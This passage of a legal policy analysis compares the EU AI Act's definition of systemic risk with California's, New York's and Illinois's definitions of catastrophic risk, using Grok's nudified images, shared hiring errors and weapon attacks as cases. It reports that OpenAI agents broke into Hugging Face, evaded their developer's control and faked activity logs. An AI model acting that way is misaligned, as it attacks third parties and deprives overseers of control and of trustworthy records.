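The legislators also amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, which added a ban on "nudifier" apps to the prohibited practices in Article 5. The European Parliament had announced in mid-January that it would push for the ban, according to Eunews. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

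The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for this. It also applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This second case covers general tools like Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

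The ban applies regardless of the model's capabilities or reach, so an app that runs an old model for ten users can break it. The legislators dealt with a widespread harm by banning it specifically, without changing the definition of systemic risk.

However, the ban doesn't cover all the images involved in the scandal. Under the recitals to the Omnibus, it excludes realistic images of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexually explicit activity. Article 5 therefore usually doesn't prohibit editing a photo to put a woman in an ordinary bikini, although users asked Grok for many such pictures and CCDH counted them.

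Enforcement has started slowly. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading.

For AI systems built into very large platforms, the Omnibus recitals make the platform's DSA risk assessment the starting point, though the AI Office can still act against breaches afterwards. For Grok, the starting point would have been three reports that did not mention it.

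### Grok and the four questions

The images clearly spread at scale. The tool was available to everyone with an X account, and each image could then pass from user to user, which is the kind of spread the DSA was written to address.

The value chain was short, since one group of companies owned the model, the chatbot and the network. But X is a product that contains the model, and the people who saw the images were using X. The German text requires the impacts themselves to spread, and even that requirement is easier to meet here than in the case of a gas attack. The women in the photos may not have used X, but the harm to them came largely from its users seeing the pictures.

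The impact is significant if damage to fundamental rights counts as damage to the Union market. The Omnibus recitals call the risk to health, safety and fundamental rights "severe" and refer to "abuse at scale". A provider would have a better defence if the market were understood in purely economic terms.

The specificity requirement is harder to meet. Apps that undress people in photos first became popular in 2017, and people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times by 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Hacker and colleagues also cite documented cases of sexualised violence through image models that were far from the frontier. On the level reading of "specific", Grok doesn't meet the requirement just by producing such images on an enormous scale, because less advanced models could produce them too.

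The timing suggests that Grok's capabilities were not the main cause. Output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's posts and fell sharply once X began charging for the tool. The model itself is unlikely to have changed enough within two weeks to explain both swings. Publicity and access did change, and the editing feature was new. Safeguards were also thin. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

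### One error in many products

Harm can also spread through products without anyone sharing anything. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer uses a different firm's software to screen applications. If each program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 50,000 of the 500,000 applications are wrongly rejected.

Suppose five programs each screen the same 100,000 applicants and wrongly reject 10% of them. If the programs make their mistakes independently, all five will wrongly reject about one applicant. If they are all built on the same model and inherit the same error, all five will wrongly reject the same 10,000 applicants. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second the same people suffer all of them. Hacker and colleagues call this a monoculture effect.

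Real products would fall somewhere in between, because firms add their own instructions, data and checks. Two studies give some idea of how similar models' mistakes are, even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

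Models from the same developer or with similar architectures tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for agreement expected by chance.

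Both studies compared models rather than finished products, so they don't show how often an error survives in software that a firm has adapted. Products built on the same model probably share more errors than rival models do, because the products start from the same parameters. Test questions may also be a poor guide to bias in hiring.

This case fits the wording on the value chain best. The error passes from the provider to a software firm, then to an employer and then to the applicant, under both the copying reading and the German text. The impact condition can be met even on the economic reading of the market. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring stops employers from finding the best workers and that biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital.

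When five firms build the same old model into their products, all five products make the same errors, just as they would with a new model. If the old model also makes more errors, it does more harm. At an error rate of 20 per cent, an older model behind all five programs would shut out 20,000 applicants instead of 10,000.

False statements follow this pattern. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 made up 40 per cent of the references it gave for literature reviews and GPT-4 made up 29 per cent. Both models are long out of date, but other studies that Hacker and colleagues cite also find that the rate falls with each generation. A provider could therefore argue that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models, since they make fewer false statements than older ones.

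The evidence on bias is mixed, so a provider and its critics could cite different studies to support opposing claims. Some training methods reduce explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to have increased with model size in OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models. One large comparison found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context.

### Whether newer models make ordinary harms worse

The best reply is that a newer model can still make a familiar type of harm much worse, through better quality, greater ease or higher volume. The level reading allows for this.

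Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, made a version of this argument about Grok. He told the Times that earlier nudifying tools never had its "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". Distribution and integration concern where the tool was available, so an older image model with the same button on the same network would have had both. Only ease of use could be a property of the model, and it also depends partly on the interface.

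The technology has also improved. Euronews reports that recent apps can make a photorealistic image from a single social media photo in seconds. But the relevant comparison is with today's less advanced models, not the apps of 2017, and many of the recent apps presumably don't run on frontier models.

A fair test would give similar users an older and a newer model with the same interface, safeguards and audience. If the older model produced a convincing image in 60 of 100 attempts and the newer one in 90, the newer model would raise the harm by half, which is small beside the fourteenfold jump at the New Year. If the older model instead succeeded only 5 times in 100, the newer one would produce eighteen times as many convincing images, and the risk could well count as specific. Researchers could also measure how often viewers take the images for real, since that affects how much the images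 hurt the person depicted.

Hacker and colleagues suggest that newer models' false statements may be more persuasive, with better prose and references that look sound, so that people act on them more often. Suppose an older model gives 40 wrong answers out of 100 and people act on a quarter of them, which makes 10 harmful answers. If a newer model gives only 20 wrong answers but people act on three quarters of them, that makes 15, so the newer model does more harm with half as many mistakes. Experiments that measure how often people act on each model's errors could show whether this happens. Hacker and colleagues call this argument a "narrow road" to recognising false statements as a systemic risk.

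They are more confident that discrimination does qualify, partly because companies use the most advanced models for more purposes and users trust them more. But relying on wide use is a problem because Article 3(65) already counts reach under impact. If reach could also establish specificity, a very popular model of modest ability, like the invented Birch, would seem to have a specific risk without any advanced capabilities.

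A narrower version of the argument is stronger. Employers and banks may give advanced models jobs they would never have given weaker ones, such as deciding on applications without a person checking. The bias would then do more harm because of what the model can do. Evidence for this would be records showing which models make such decisions and whether firms removed human checks when they switched to a stronger model.

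The two studies of shared errors offer the most interesting support, because they suggest that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If one company's model wrongly rejects an applicant, its rivals' models might then be increasingly likely to do the same. That harm could be specific to advanced models even if they make fewer errors in total. However, an error that rival models arrive at separately, perhaps from similar training data, doesn't travel from one to the other through a value chain. Shared errors therefore come closest to passing the capability test but are the hardest to fit to the requirement that a risk spread through the value chain.

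The Omnibus did little about errors and bias of this kind. It lets providers of AI models process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but it expressly does not require them to look for it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require risk management for software that screens job applicants, but this duty falls on the software's provider and usually not on the developer of the underlying model.

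### The comparison with a lone attacker

Article 3(65) requires both capability and spread. The most advanced models probably make an attack by one person with a pathogen or poison gas markedly more likely, so such an attack meets the capability requirement, but there is a dispute over what spreads. The Grok images and the recurring error meet the spread requirement but probably not the capability one.

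For someone who wants the risk covered, failing to show that a newer model makes an ordinary harm markedly worse is a more serious problem than failing to show that an attack propagates. Propagation is a question of interpretation, and a court could accept that access to the model's help is what spreads. But how much worse a newer model makes the harm is mostly a question of fact, so if nobody has run the comparison, a provider can say there is no evidence of a difference. It also has little reason to look for any.

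Because xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter, it can't drop the risk of a lone attacker with a biological weapon from its assessment, even if nobody has ever attempted such an attack. But it may drop the risk of child sexual abuse material if it finds that older models pose that risk just as much, regardless of what happened on X in January.

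## Laws and proposals that define the risk another way

American states define the risk by the harm a single incident could do, which avoids the argument about propagation. The most developed proposal for changing the EU definition, by Hacker and colleagues, mainly addresses a different problem, the definition's link to the most advanced capabilities.

### California's "catastrophic risk"

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required leading AI companies to have yearly outside audits and a kill switch for their models. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, then compromised, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

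The act covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk from internal use of their models.

The text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

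- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (its term for a general-purpose model). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An earlier draft set a higher casualty threshold of more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

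California's definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model and contains nothing about reach, a market or a value chain, so a model needs no customers to fall under it. It therefore covers the employee who designs a pathogen with a model the company never intends to sell, a case the EU's propagation clause might exclude.

The exclusion for public information serves partly the same purpose as the word "specific" in the EU definition, but it makes a different comparison. Article 3(65) compares the most advanced models with other models, at least on the level reading. California compares a model's information with what people can find without any such model. The laboratory trials that gave one group a model and the other only the internet are therefore closer to California's comparison. A developer there also can't exclude a risk by pointing to an older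 model that gives the same help, so a risk doesn't drop out of the definition when newer models overtake the one that poses it.

The figures make the definition look more exact than it is. A developer has to judge the risk before any attack happens, and "foreseeable and material" sets no minimum probability. If a developer thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is one death a year, and the act doesn't specify whether that risk is material.

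The word "incident" is also undefined. If a model ran a fraud on its own for six months and took $600 from each of two million people, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but a lawyer could count them as one incident or as two million.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act close to California's, and the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, single-incident requirement, kinds of conduct and exclusions.

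The main differences are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, and that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. The New York act also specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so if a break-in cut a company's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

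Wiley's summary of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk wrongly limits the third kind of conduct to evading control in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Those words come from the bill's definition of a reportable incident, so a developer who relied on the summary would think the definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than it is.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of the other two states.

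It is uncertain whether these laws will last. In late 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The override would apply to laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it would presumably cover all three laws.

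The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, late November 2026). The argument doesn't apply to Congress, which can override state law by statute.

### The cases under California's wording

The act's definition fairly clearly covers the case of a subscriber who makes a pathogen with an AI assistant and releases it in a city, provided the model is large enough. Help with weapons is first on the act's list, and a contagious disease could infect far more than 50 people. The victims could fall ill weeks apart and in different countries, because the act requires only that the harm arise from a single incident, which here is the release. The definition doesn't require anything to have spread through a value chain.

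The developer has more room to argue about what counts as "expert-level" assistance. The term probably covers advice that saves a biologist meaningful time, as the specialists found with Claude Mythos 5.1, but not help that only lets a beginner follow a published protocol.

A poison gas attack on a station that killed 40 people and seriously injured eight would fall three short of the threshold. But the developer assesses the risk in advance, and gas in a crowded station could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so the risk can qualify even if the eventual attack does not. If 20 people each used the same model to make a poison and each killed five people, 100 people would die, but no single incident would be large enough. On the copying reading of Article 3(65), those attacks would count together, because the risk grows as more people get access to the model.

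The Hugging Face break-in fits two kinds of conduct on California's list, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded OpenAI's control. Under the act, a developer should assess the risk that such agents might do $1 billion of damage next time. But the break-in injured nobody and did far less damage than that, so whether OpenAI had to report it depends on the act's separate definition of a critical safety incident.

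Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the incident against that definition, which is the same in all three states. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the incident may meet some of these conditions but doubt it meets them all. The last condition seems the hardest to meet.

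They wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. According to Mission Local, a report published in late August found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes it easier to show deception, but not the increase in catastrophic risk. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered it. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

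Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the fourth category is circular. A developer has to report an incident only if it is already established that the incident involved deception and showed a greater risk, but officials need the report to find that out. The EU has a similar gap, because its definition of a serious incident also requires harm. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks.

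The Grok images meet no part of California's definition. Users asked for them, so the model was not acting without human oversight, and making sexualised images is not among the listed crimes. The harm was mostly neither serious physical injury nor property damage, and it came from millions of separate requests, so it can't be added up as a single incident. The error that makes five hiring programs reject the same 10,000 applicants falls outside the definition for the same reasons.

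More surprisingly, the list also leaves out ordinary accidents. If a model that runs railway signals made a mistake and 300 people died in a collision, the accident would not be covered, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, attacked a computer, evaded control or done something that would be murder if a person did it. In its findings at the start of the act, the legislature expresses concern about "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, but the list covers only malfunctions in which a model evades control or does something that would be a serious crime.

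Some models fall outside California's act. Alder, the invented model with 900 users, was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is a systemic-risk model in the EU but not a frontier model in California. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably isn't a frontier model either. Its predecessor's training took roughly 10²⁵ operations on the earlier estimate, and the further training would have had to use about nine times as much again to reach California's threshold. Even if an open model were large enough, the act would cover its cyberattacks only if it carried them out largely by itself. An attack that criminals direct at each step has human oversight, so it isn't on the act's list.

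### The framework of Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh

California keeps its definition of the risk fairly separate from its choice of which models to cover. In its findings, the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks, but says it is leaving them out for now to avoid burdening smaller companies. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to separate the definition from the choice of models as well, and they would go further by letting a risk count as systemic whichever model posed it.

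They would judge risks by the four criteria mentioned in the pathogen case, which are scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity. They look for systemic risks at four levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| One model | a biased language model behind many tools for hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | institutions whose models learned from similar data make the same trades in a crisis |
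| A model and a platform | Grok's images on X |
| A model and an institution | software that allocates police patrols using records shaped by past bias |

False statements show how the criteria work. ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues consider this a serious harm to one person but not a systemic risk if such cases remain rare. Plausible falsehoods become a systemic risk when they reach people across the Union, influence their decisions and weaken trust in shared sources, including evidence in court. Correcting each statement doesn't restore that trust.

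The framework doesn't set a minimum for any criterion or specify how many a risk must meet. That is reasonable for analysis, but a provider facing a fine would need a more definite test. The framework's second level includes coordinated failures among autonomous agents, which describes OpenAI's agents well. But the damage at Hugging Face was small, so the incident would meet the criterion of scale only if that criterion covers what the agents could have done.

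Their proposed changes to the Act would remove the restriction to the most advanced models and the condition about the Union market from the definition. Any significant risk to an interest that the Act protects, such as public health or fundamental rights, would then be systemic if it could spread widely down the value chain. The Grok images and the hiring error would qualify much more easily. The changes would also solve the puzzle about Birch, the widely used model of modest ability, because a provider designated for its model's reach would have systemic risks to assess.

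But the definition would treat the lone attacker much the same, because Hacker and colleagues keep the propagation requirement. They seem to consider it easy to meet. When they apply the Act's definition to discrimination and environmental harm, they examine the link to advanced models and the effect on the market, but don't test propagation separately. Carbon emissions from training a model don't pass from its provider to a software firm and then to a bank, so a strict reading of the requirement would exclude environmental harm too, although they argue that it already qualifies.

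The drawback of their reform would be a much longer list of risks. Bias and false statements occur in practically every general-purpose model, and providers would have to assess them alongside weapons and loss of control. Limiting the duties to certain providers would spare small firms, but it wouldn't shorten the assessments for the largest ones or reduce the number of topics the AI Office has to check. Other rules, such as the ban on nudifying apps and the duties for high-risk hiring software, would also cover some of the harms.

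### Other proposals from 2025 and 2026

The EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 revised the Act but did not change the definition. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that systemic risks can arise during training, before deployment, because they come from a model's capabilities. On that view, the risk does not depend on a value chain. The paper concentrates on documentation, monitoring and liability, and doesn't propose new wording for Article 3(65).

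One of its comparisons applies directly to the lone attacker. The operator of a nuclear plant is liable for harm that other people cause if its own security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues conclude that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when someone misuses their systems. Under such a rule, a court would decide whether the company took enough care, without having to decide whether the harm was systemic. However, courts would normally apply the rule after the attack, whereas Article 55 requires providers to look for the danger beforehand.

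Arnold and Llerena would use broader definitions for lighter duties. A short report takes little effort to file, so the trigger for reporting should be broad and include loss of control or theft of a model, even if nobody is hurt. Narrower categories could be kept for more demanding disclosures. The EU could do something similar by keeping a strict definition for mitigation duties and requiring reports of near misses under a looser one.

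### Two edits to the propagation clause

Smaller changes to Article 3(65) could help with one-off harms. The two edits below are illustrations and do not come from any official draft.

The first makes severity an alternative to propagation. The definition would end with the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain or could cause severe harm in a single event". The second removes propagation from the definition and adds a sentence listing factors that determine whether an impact is significant. These include whether the risk can propagate at scale across the value chain, how quickly the harm would happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and how few people could cause it. The Code's contributing characteristics already include versions of the last three factors.

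| Case | Reform by Hacker and colleagues | Severity as an alternative | Propagation as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person attacks a station with poison gas | still disputed | covered if the harm could be severe | covered if the impact could be significant |
| A company's internal model attacks a hospital | still disputed | the same, unless the research exemption applies | the same, unless the research exemption applies |
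| Grok posts sexualised images | probably covered | no change | no change |
| The same hiring error occurs in many products | probably covered | no change | no change |

Both edits would settle the case of the lone attacker without relying on the argument that access to the model spreads. They would also remove the odd result that an agent's break-in may count if the target is a software registry but not if it is a hospital. Neither would bring in the Grok images or the hiring error, which already meet the propagation requirement but not the capability requirement.

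Severity could work as an alternative to propagation only if "severe" meant more than "significant". Otherwise every risk with a significant impact due to its harmful effects would qualify, and the propagation clause would exclude nothing. The legislators could borrow California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but these would exclude fewer risks than they seem to. Providers assess what could foreseeably happen, and a train can carry several hundred people, so Alder's provider would have to assess the railway collision even though it killed only thirty people in the example. Providers would therefore have to consider rare accidents in customers' products that they know little about. The word "systemic" would also fit badly because an isolated disaster would qualify, a problem California avoided by calling the risk catastrophic.

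Treating propagation as a factor instead of a requirement would make the law less certain. At present nobody knows exactly what has to propagate, but one judgment from the Court of Justice could settle the question for every provider. A judgment on how to weigh four factors would settle little beyond the case before the court. The Commission would gain discretion, and a provider that had not signed the Code could be fined for weighing the factors differently from the Commission.

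The list could go into an annex that the Commission can amend by delegated act, as it can with the criteria for designating models. That would make the list easier to update, but Parliament and the Council would have less control over which risks the law covers.

A provider would also have less reason to examine downstream products. If access has to propagate, the provider in the pathogen example has to test the €20 assistant as well as its own chat service. With propagation as only one factor among several, the provider could find the risk of an attack systemic because of its severity alone, and never examine the assistant that the attacker used. The AI Office could object, because Article 55 would still require the provider to mitigate the risk wherever the model is in use, but the definition itself would no longer direct the provider to the value chain.
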